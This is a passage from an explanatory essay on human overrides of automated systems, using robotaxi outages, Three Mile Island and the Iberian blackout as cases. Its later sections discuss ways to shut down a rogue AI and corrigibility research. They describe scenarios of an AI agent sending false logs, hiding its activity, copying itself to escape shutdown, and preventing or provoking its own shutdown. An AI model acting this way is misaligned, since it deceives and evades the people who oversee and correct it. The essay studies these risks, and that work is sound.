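| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about that car |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a street near a fire |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car near the fire |
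| 5:55 pm | Staff call again to ask when help will reach the ambulance; Waymo suspends service at about this time |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA gives no information about the patient. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At a public hearing in March, Waymo apologised and explained that the surge in cars' requests for advice had delayed its answers both to the cars and on the hotline, which the city was using to ask for cars to be removed.

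The override that worked was a phone call from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's chief executive. Lurie said the company complied with his request to take the cars off the road. But cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended service, and reports to the city peaked in the next two hours. Relying on the mayor to contact the company is also a poor emergency procedure, though it had happened before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times one evening in June 2025 without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

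Waymo and the city both had a stake in how the regulator saw the evening's events. Waymo argued that they raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rule-making, while the city wanted mandatory emergency plans. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city counted at least four. The city acknowledged that it could not use its records to cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Its times for individual calls are stronger evidence because dispatchers record them for their own work.

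Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the illustration, cutting requests by a third, from 60 to 40 a minute, would prevent the backlog. But the cars would then act with less human checking on an evening when the streets are unusually chaotic. Waymo's accounts don't show how many of the 7,000 crossings the cars made without a confirmation, which would be the best evidence that they can manage without one.

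### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop together

In San Francisco, the remote staff were busy but could generally still reach the cars. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, may have lost that connection. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police attributed the stop to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries.

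The police stated that passengers had got out safely, and the officer said the doors could open, but local media reported people trapped for nearly two hours. Both accounts can be true, because some of the cars had stopped on elevated expressways, where getting out could be dangerous. Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car had stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors worked, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing.

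The emergency buttons also seem to have worked for some passengers and failed for others:

- One passenger pressed the SOS button after ten minutes, got an answer within seconds and left by the door, according to the Chinese site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).
- Another pressed the button repeatedly and the system hung up each time. This passenger then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, as the news site ifeng reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).
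- Lu could not reach customer service. Only after the SOS system responded did the car move off the main carriageway.

Lu's account suggests that at least one car could still drive to a better place but did so only when prompted. Baidu offered Lu two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers as compensation, which Lu considered too little for the lost time and distress.

#### The missing explanation

Nobody outside the company and the authorities knows for certain why the cars stopped. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication with the central system rather than a fault in the driving software. A July commentary on ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a programmed stop, but it cites no official finding. The explanation is plausible and fits the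 "network issue" that an automated voice announced in Lu's car after half an hour.

Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the investigation's findings. As of late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not. Without a published cause, other operators can't check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

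Regulators nevertheless acted against the whole industry. They stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and told local governments to review their programmes, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The review ended in late June, and regulators then gradually resumed issuing permits. By August, passengers could order Baidu's cars again in some outlying parts of Wuhan.

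On 30 July, China also approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, according to a ministry notice in the newspaper Legal Daily, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard also sets rules for when and how a car must fall back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. According to the ifeng commentary, the June draft required cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their onboard systems. Work on the standard began in 2025, so the outage did not prompt it, but the outage did make the rule about lost connections seem overdue.

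#### Why stopping was not a safe state

A car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway becomes an obstacle, although stopping is usually a safe state for machines such as lifts and factory robots. A driver who approaches it at 80 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard will travel about 33 metres before braking and another 35 while braking. If the driver notices the stationary car from less than about 70 metres away, they will hit it or have to swerve. At that speed, 70 metres takes about three seconds, so no remote operator could help in time. The Wuhan stoppage led to several rear-end collisions, according to TechNode.

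Stopping may still be right for some faults. A car whose cameras and other sensors have all failed can't safely drive to the hard shoulder. But a car that has lost only its connection can still detect the road, and Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over instead of stopping in moving traffic. The safe state depends on what has failed and where the car is, and the car has to work out both without outside help.

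It also depends on how many cars stop. Police can direct traffic around one stationary robotaxi on a wide street, but a hundred of them block the lanes that tow trucks and rescuers need. Engineers who test one car at a time would miss this problem, just as the designers of the British trains' lock-out apparently didn't plan for one dip in frequency stopping many trains together.

Engineering definitions don't rule out unsafe stops. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that a stop should have to meet a minimum level of safety to count as one. By this reasoning, a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.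 Companies market robotaxis as level 4, which doesn't require such a person.

### A school that could not turn off its lights

At Minnechaug Regional High School in Wilbraham, Massachusetts, about 7,000 lights stayed on day and night from 24 August 2021, as NBC Boston's *The Lights Have Been On At a Massachusetts School* reported. The detection part of the time test took no effort, because anyone who drove past at night could see the problem, but the district could not turn the lights off until early 2023.

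The lighting system did not use AI. When the town rebuilt the school in 2012, contractors installed a networked system from Fifth Light, a Canadian company that Cooper Lighting bought the same year, according to Inside Lighting's *Faulty Controls Have Kept School Lights On Since 2021* (2023). A central server with remote access controlled the lights. Malware corrupted the server, which put the system into its default mode, with the lights on, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's press release *IG Shapiro Calls on School Building Authority to Adopt Measures*.

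Leaving the lights on by default was sensible for an evening, since light does little harm and a sudden blackout on a crowded staircase could injure people. It became a problem because the designers had provided no way out of that state, and the lights stayed on for 18 months. The school had no administrative access to the server, no backup copy of the software to restore it from and no override switch. The pandemic and shortages of parts delayed the repair further. Contractors eventually reprogrammed the lighting zones, as NECN reported, and the lights could go off again.

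Nobody was hurt, but the money wasted from the first night onward could not be recovered. American School & University's *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000* (2023) puts the extra running costs and repairs together at that minimum of $100,000, or roughly $6,000 a month. With an ordinary wall switch for each corridor, a caretaker could have ended most of the waste in an evening.

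A building owner who buys an AI controller could end up in the same position. The model may run on the vendor's computers, the vendor may change hands, and the people who understood the installation may have left. Before the sale, the owner can ask for three things that Minnechaug lacked: the administrator's password, a backup of the software that someone has tried restoring, and a switch that works without the server. All three are cheap to provide during construction, and the vendor has little reason to provide them afterwards.

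### Colorado: an electricity company disables the override

Minnechaug's missing switch was an oversight. In Colorado, an electricity company deliberately took away an override that its customers were used to having.

Xcel Energy's AC Rewards, a demand response programme, pays customers to let the utility raise the setpoints of their smart thermostats when electricity is scarce. Customers could normally cancel a change at the thermostat, but on 30 August 2022, a hot day, about 22,000 of them could not for several hours. Their thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency. One customer told the Denver television station Denver7 that the thermostat had locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and others wrote on social media that their homes had reached as much as 88 °F (31 °C). Nothing in the public accounts suggests that AI was involved.

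Customers had volunteered for the programme, and received $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. In Xcel's defence, an executive told the station that customers had agreed to give up some control, and that this was the first time in the programme's six years that they could not override a change. The company blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning.

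The needs of the grid are a stronger argument for blocking overrides than the contract. If each of the 22,000 homes uses 1 kW less, the company saves 22 MW. One customer's override reduces that saving by only 1 kW, so each customer has good reason to override and leave the saving to the neighbours. If half of them do, only 11 MW remains, and more people will be tempted on the hottest days. Grid operators plan for emergencies with resources they can count on. If the saving falls short, they may have to cut off whole districts. People there, including those who never joined the programme, would lose their fridges and fans as well as their air conditioning.

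But the customers had agreed to the programme as they knew it. The override had always worked during the previous six years, so many probably thought of it as part of the deal, whatever the terms allowed. People who sign up for $100 in spring also know little about how their home will feel on an August afternoon when a child is sick. The company knows even less, because a thermostat can measure the temperature of a hallway but not the residents' health.

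The result of the time test depends on the home. A healthy adult can stay at 26 °C indefinitely without harm, but a frail person in a house at 31 °C may come to harm within hours, and an override that returns in the evening could come too late. The same lock on all 22,000 homes is therefore almost certain to be wrong for a few of them.

An emergency exit need not affect the grid much. If 2 percent of the homes had used one, Xcel would have lost 0.44 MW of the 22 MW. The company could let customers leave an event but forfeit that year's $25, which would discourage people who are merely uncomfortable from leaving. It could also program the thermostats to release the lock above a certain indoor temperature, which they already measure. Either rule would keep most of the saving. Customers' consent is a reasonable justification for a penalty on using an override, but it is a weak reason to deny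 an override to people whose circumstances the company can't see.

### Cutting the power to the AI itself

When every other override fails, people often propose cutting power to the computers that run the AI. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law if an AI system escaped its operators' control.

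They place a power cut at the top of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The AI's developer or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
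| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's computers |
| 4 | Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network links | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running |

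Data centres install batteries and generators to keep their computers running if the grid connection is lost. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept sites running after they were cut off. If an official ordered a utility to disconnect a data centre, its computers might therefore keep running until the generators ran out of fuel, and the generators can run for as long as fuel is delivered.

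Finding the right breaker could be just as hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones that could have produced it. In one scenario from the paper, a mid-sized firm runs an AI agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while it sends the firm false logs. By the time anyone notices, much of the time before harm occurs has already passed.

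The law adds further delay. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to cross a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and few courts issue orders that quickly. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against a system that can move this easily, and limit their analysis to systems that can't.

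They also leave aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Their conclusion applies to a middle range of cases, where the AI is dangerous enough to stop but the authorities still feel bound by ordinary procedure. It rests on a careful reading of the law and the engineering, and no such case has tested it. A new statute could remove some of the legal obstacles, but it would not remove the generators.

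Companies are working on faster ways to shut down AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. The company overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DW reported that a "kill switch" proposal by US congressman Ted Lieu would also have companies use software to disable or throttle a rogue model. Automatic shutdown can cut the time it takes to order a shutdown from days to seconds, but it still depends on detecting the problem, which a capable system might try to prevent.

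Cutting power to the data centre has another drawback when an AI runs buildings, signals or substations, because the AI's last commands may stay in force. The people responsible for the equipment can usually disconnect the AI at their own end, for example with a breaker's local/remote switch, without finding the data centre or waiting for a judge.

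## Whether human intervention makes the outcome better

In San Francisco and Wuhan, people knew something was wrong but could not act in time. Even an override that works as intended can make things worse if the automatic controller was right.

Whether overrides improve safety therefore depends on how often each of them makes mistakes. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong. An operator who reviews them all corrects 9 of the 10, but also overrides 2 percent of the 990 good decisions, or about 20. The number of bad outcomes rises from 10 to about 21. In general, overriding reduces total harm only if

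p · c · H₁ > (1 − p) · f · H₂.

Here p is the share of the controller's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the operator corrects, and f is the share of good decisions that the operator wrongly overrides. H₁ is the average harm from a controller's mistake and H₂ the average harm from a mistaken override. If the two harms are equal, the operator in this example helps only if f is below about 0.9 percent. If a controller's mistake does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the same operator cuts the total harm from 100 units to about 30.

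A better controller makes fewer mistakes, so the operator has fewer decisions to correct and must take more care not to override good ones. Automation also tends to make operators worse at the job.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest. In many plants, the rest means handling rare emergencies. Operators used to prepare for these by running the plant on ordinary days, and automation takes away that practice.

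An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may take over like a beginner. That operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. The takeover also comes when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual.

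Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. In manually run plants, some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic controller within a minute has no time for this.

Watching the controller is no easier. Experiments on vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the controller instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a chiller is slowly failing, the controller may hold the room at 24 °C by opening a cooling valve a little wider each day. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature suddenly starts to climb.

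The hardest problem for an operator is deciding when to disagree with the computer. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has little basis for rejecting any particular decision. Bainbridge called judging those decisions "an impossible task". It is even harder when the controller learned its behaviour from data, because the operator can't look up the rule it followed.

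Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Shanghai's traffic police may face the same problem if new recruits never learn to adjust the lights by hand.

Some researchers think this tradition undervalues people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), named after the earlier *Ironies of Automation*, argues that engineers treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability to remove, although few of their own procedures and designs would work without it. An operator who departs from the manual may be making a mistake or may have noticed something its writers missed. Both count as overrides, so a record of how often people intervene can't show whether they are helping.

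### Experiments on taking over

Bainbridge argued mostly from experience and earlier studies. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with an expert system, a program that recommends choices using rules taken from human experts. The experiment compared five levels of automation:

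- the participant decided alone;
- the system gave advice;
- the system acted if the participant agreed;
- the system acted unless the participant objected;
- the system acted by itself.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Awareness was lowest under full automation and fell less among participants who had kept some control. Those with less awareness had still taken in the basic information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because participants had gone from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

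The experiment measured delays in choosing a route, not accidents, and it used a program much simpler than current AI. But such delays matter for overrides because every extra second of diagnosis leaves less time to act before harm occurs.

A second experiment suggests that the effect depends on which part of the job is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 participants run a simulated control task, with the work split between person and computer in different ways. Performance in normal conditions improved most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, participants recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Having the computer choose between options reduced workload and improved awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

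This is a problem for designers, because the routine work that people most want to hand over may be what keeps them ready to intervene. Google saved work when it stopped having data-centre staff apply the AI's recommendations by hand, but judging by this evidence, it could also have left them less prepared to take over.

In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by car insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. They usually responded quickly, and escalated warnings became much rarer after the first week. But the drivers learned to fit their distractions around the warnings. The study shows that alarms can change behaviour without making people attentive. It was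 too small to measure how often a distracted driver would fail to prevent a crash.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together tended to improve the result when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. The experiments covered tasks such as diagnosing medical cases and spotting fake content, so they are weak evidence about taking over a machine within seconds. They also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so a person's changes probably make the result worse on more tasks now.

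None of this research tested experienced operators on a real grid. Two large accidents, both involving conventional automation rather than AI, show what can happen when such operators intervene.

### Three Mile Island: operators turn down the cooling

Before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, US regulators had assumed that operators could only improve safety. Roger Mattson, a director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the prevailing view was that "the operator was a force for good". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that this assumption made safety studies that left operators out seem cautious.

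At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of one of the reactors. A relief valve opened as designed to relieve the pressure, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it.

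Emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor system under pressure. The level was rising, and they had learned not to let the tank fill completely, because a full tank would make the system hard to control. So they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

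The water level in the pressuriser was misleading because the stuck valve was on top of it. Water and steam moved towards the opening, so the pressuriser filled up while the reactor was losing water. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could have replaced three times that much at 1,000 gallons a minute, but at 100 gallons a minute they left a net loss of more than 200. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them alone.

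The operators had more than enough time for an override. They noticed a change, diagnosed it incorrectly, sent a command and saw the pumps respond, all well before any damage to the core.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind. Instruments that would have helped went off scale.

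In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators also interfered with the emergency injection. That reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged the company to send plants clear instructions. The company still had not done so when the accident happened at Three Mile Island thirteen months later.

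### The Iberian blackout: a successful fix with a side effect

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. A panel of 49 experts appointed by ENTSO-E, the European network of grid operators, found no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). Manual measures helped create the conditions for the blackout, but the final collapse consisted almost entirely of automatic actions.

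The trouble began with oscillations, in which power surges back and forth between parts of a grid, like weights joined by springs. Spain had two episodes in the half hour before the blackout, from 12:03 and from 12:19. Operators responded in four ways, which Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, lists with their side effects:

- They reconnected ten transmission lines to strengthen the grid.
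- They reduced exports to France.
- They disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage.
- They changed a direct-current link to France to send a constant amount of power.

The oscillations stopped. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 reconnected lines and reports that damping rose from near zero to about 6 percent in the first episode and 4 percent in the second. At 6 percent, each swing is about 31 percent smaller than the one before, so an oscillation that repeats every 1.6 seconds shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in ten seconds.

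But the first three measures also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line tends to lower the voltage when it carries a lot of power and raise it when it carries little. Reconnecting lines spread the power over more lines, and reducing exports left less power to carry. With fewer reactors connected, less equipment was pulling the voltage down.

At 12:32, the oscillations had ended and the voltage was still within its limits. The collapse took less than a minute and a half.

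| Time | Event | Manual or automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Operators respond to two oscillations | Manual |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW | Changes in output at the plants |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW | Automatic |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW | Automatic |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW | Automatic |
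| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | Relays cut off customers to reduce demand | Automatic |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Automatic |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | Automatic |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. The wind and solar plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, but in fixed proportion to the power they produced. When plants near Granada disconnected, they stopped doing this, so the voltage rose and more plants reached the level at which their protective equipment switched them off.

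*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the expert panel judged manual voltage control too slow to stop the blackout in the last 38 seconds. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest manually and did not have time. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

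Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for power stations that failed to adjust to the voltage as the rules required. The company had an interest in blaming the power stations. The panel found that some conventional generators did fall short, which supports part of the company's explanation, but it also listed the slow manual switching as a cause.

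The operators had good reason to act against the oscillations. In the western United States in August 1996, an oscillation grew from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds and caused a blackout. Several grid operators there later adopted rules for strengthening the grid when oscillations appear, including by switching in lines. The Spanish operators were following a protocol they shared with their French colleagues. It worked against the oscillations but used up part of the grid's margin against another danger.

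Grid operators had a better opportunity to use their judgement in the ten minutes between the second oscillation and the voltage rise. They had time to reconnect equipment, and they reconnected some reactors, which helped to steady the voltage. But they would have needed to know how little margin remained, and much of the information was missing. For example, they could not observe most small rooftop solar systems. The panel recommended showing operators in real time how much capacity they have left to control the voltage.

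The automatic systems also had serious faults. Protective devices at some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules required, so the plants left the grid too early. The relays that cut off customers worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further. However, Bialek notes that blocking the relays would not have prevented the blackout.

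### When the automatic system should prevail

Speed is the clearest reason to let an automatic system act without a person's permission. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need an automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the damage would be unacceptable. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel therefore recommended automatic control of shunt reactors.

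Three Mile Island gives a different reason, because the operators had plenty of time. An operator surrounded by alarms may misjudge when it is safe to stop emergency cooling, which an engineer can work out calmly in advance. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants with similar reactors to keep automatic injection running until specific conditions were met, such as the cooling water being well below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but no longer just because the pressuriser was filling up.

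The main objection to functions that nobody can override is that their designers can be wrong too. Siemens had a good safety reason for stopping train drivers from clearing some lock-outs themselves, but its rule left 22 trains waiting for technicians after the British power cut of 2019. Such a function may fail in situations its designers did not foresee, such as the Iberian blackout, which was the first of its kind in Europe.

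Designers can often restrict overrides in one direction only, instead of allowing or blocking them all. A laboratory, for example, might let anyone increase the ventilation at once but require a second person or a reading from an independent gas sensor to reduce it below a minimum. This works if one direction is clearly safer. It would not have worked for the Spanish grid, where measures against the oscillations raised the voltage, and measures against high voltage could have weakened the damping of the oscillations.

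### Keeping people able to judge

People who can override a controller need information that does not come from it. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the relief valve could have shown that the valve was open. Bainbridge recommended wiring the most important displays directly to the equipment and using software for the details. An operator who sees a building only through the AI's summary is in a similar position to the Three Mile Island operators who trusted the indicator light, because the same mistake may have produced both the summary and the bad command.

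Drills can restore some of the practice that automation removes. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised training people in general strategies rather than specific responses. She noted that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. Drills also need to include the other organisations involved. The Iberian panel recommended regular joint exercises for grid companies and power producers.

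Bainbridge's most direct suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, though people will usually do the routine work less well than the automatic controller. If traffic officers ran a junction by hand for one quiet hour a month and each of 3,000 drivers lost ten seconds, the total delay would be a little over eight hours. That seems reasonable if it means the officers can run the junction when the AI fails. Operators of an emergency cooling system need a simulator, because practising on the real system would be reckless.

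These measures reduce mistaken overrides but don't eliminate them. The remaining mistakes also matter to people who design AI to accept human correction, because an AI has less reason to defer to a person who is often wrong. None of the measures helps when harm occurs faster than a person can respond.

### The moral crumple zone

Giving a person an override can also change who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a largely automatic system fails, people hold the nearest operator responsible, even if that operator had little real control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

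Three Mile Island is one of Elish's examples. Other investigators had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but did not accept this as a full explanation. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on the warning from the Davis-Besse plant, all of which had made the operators' mistake much more likely.

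In a later case that did involve AI, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

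The driver could well have saved Herzberg's life by looking up, and Elish's idea does not excuse the failure to do so. But the job was to watch a car that usually drove itself properly, and 35 years earlier Bainbridge had described that kind of monitoring as beyond human ability. Uber chose that arrangement, and the Safety Board criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly.

A fair judgement of an operator has to start with what they could see, how long they had, and whether they had ever practised the action that others now say they should have taken. In Spain, the experts said they were not assigning liability. The competition regulator has since opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. For now, then, the scrutiny is on the organisations that set up the controls, not on the staff on shift that day.

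## Whether the AI itself will accept being overridden

When an operator switches a pump from Auto to Hand, an ordinary controller does not try to regain control. An AI that learns from the results of its commands, or plans several steps ahead, could change its behavior after an override, perhaps in ways that make the next override harder. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, interruption and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for it.

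Most research on corrigibility is mathematical and concerns simplified agents, meaning programs that choose actions to achieve a goal. When researchers write that an agent "prefers" an action or has an "incentive" to take it, they mean the action scores highest when measured against the agent's goal. The arguments don't depend on the AI having feelings or a survival instinct.

### Why a goal can get in the way of correction

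Suppose an AI's only goal is to cut a building's electricity bill. It leaves the upper floors too cold, so the engineers decide to add comfort to its goal. This will raise the bill, so if the AI can foresee the change and prevent it, preventing it scores higher under the old goal than allowing it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this holds even if the AI has worked out that the engineers always meant to include comfort, because its actions still follow the goal they gave it. Almost any goal also gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal while it is off.

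Soares and colleagues expect a corrigible AI to let people alter it or turn it off, and preferably to help them. It should not try to deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new program it creates must also be corrigible.

An engineer might try to get this behaviour by rewarding the AI for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but choosing the size of the reward is hard. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will. It could give up 1 point of its ordinary score to cut that chance to 10 percent, for example by hiding a fault, or to raise it to 90 percent by causing one.

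| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the AI gets a small reward when the button is pressed, it does best by preventing the press, and if the reward is large, it does best by provoking one. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general. Provoking a press could be the more dangerous failure on a power grid, because an AI that can't reach the button itself might do something alarming enough to make an operator press it.

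In this example, a reward of 10 removes both incentives because it equals what the AI would score by carrying on. In a real building that score changes with the weather and the time of day, so engineers would have to keep adjusting the reward to match it. An AI that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it.

Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would solve the problem, because the AI could still search for unpenalized ways to influence people. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They also acknowledge that their model assumes engineers can define a safe shutdown, which is often difficult.

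*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the problem with a proof that no single reward can meet all five criteria drawn from the work of Soares and colleagues across a broad class of situations, including some in which the AI can rewrite its own reward. A suitable reward could still exist for a particular cooling controller that has no access to its own code.

### The off-switch game

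Another approach is to make the AI unsure whether its plan is good, so that a person's objection becomes useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

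For example, a building's AI might consider turning off a chiller to save electricity. There is a 70 percent chance that the other chillers can provide enough cooling, an outcome worth +10, and a 30 percent chance that they can't, an outcome worth −20.

| The AI's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
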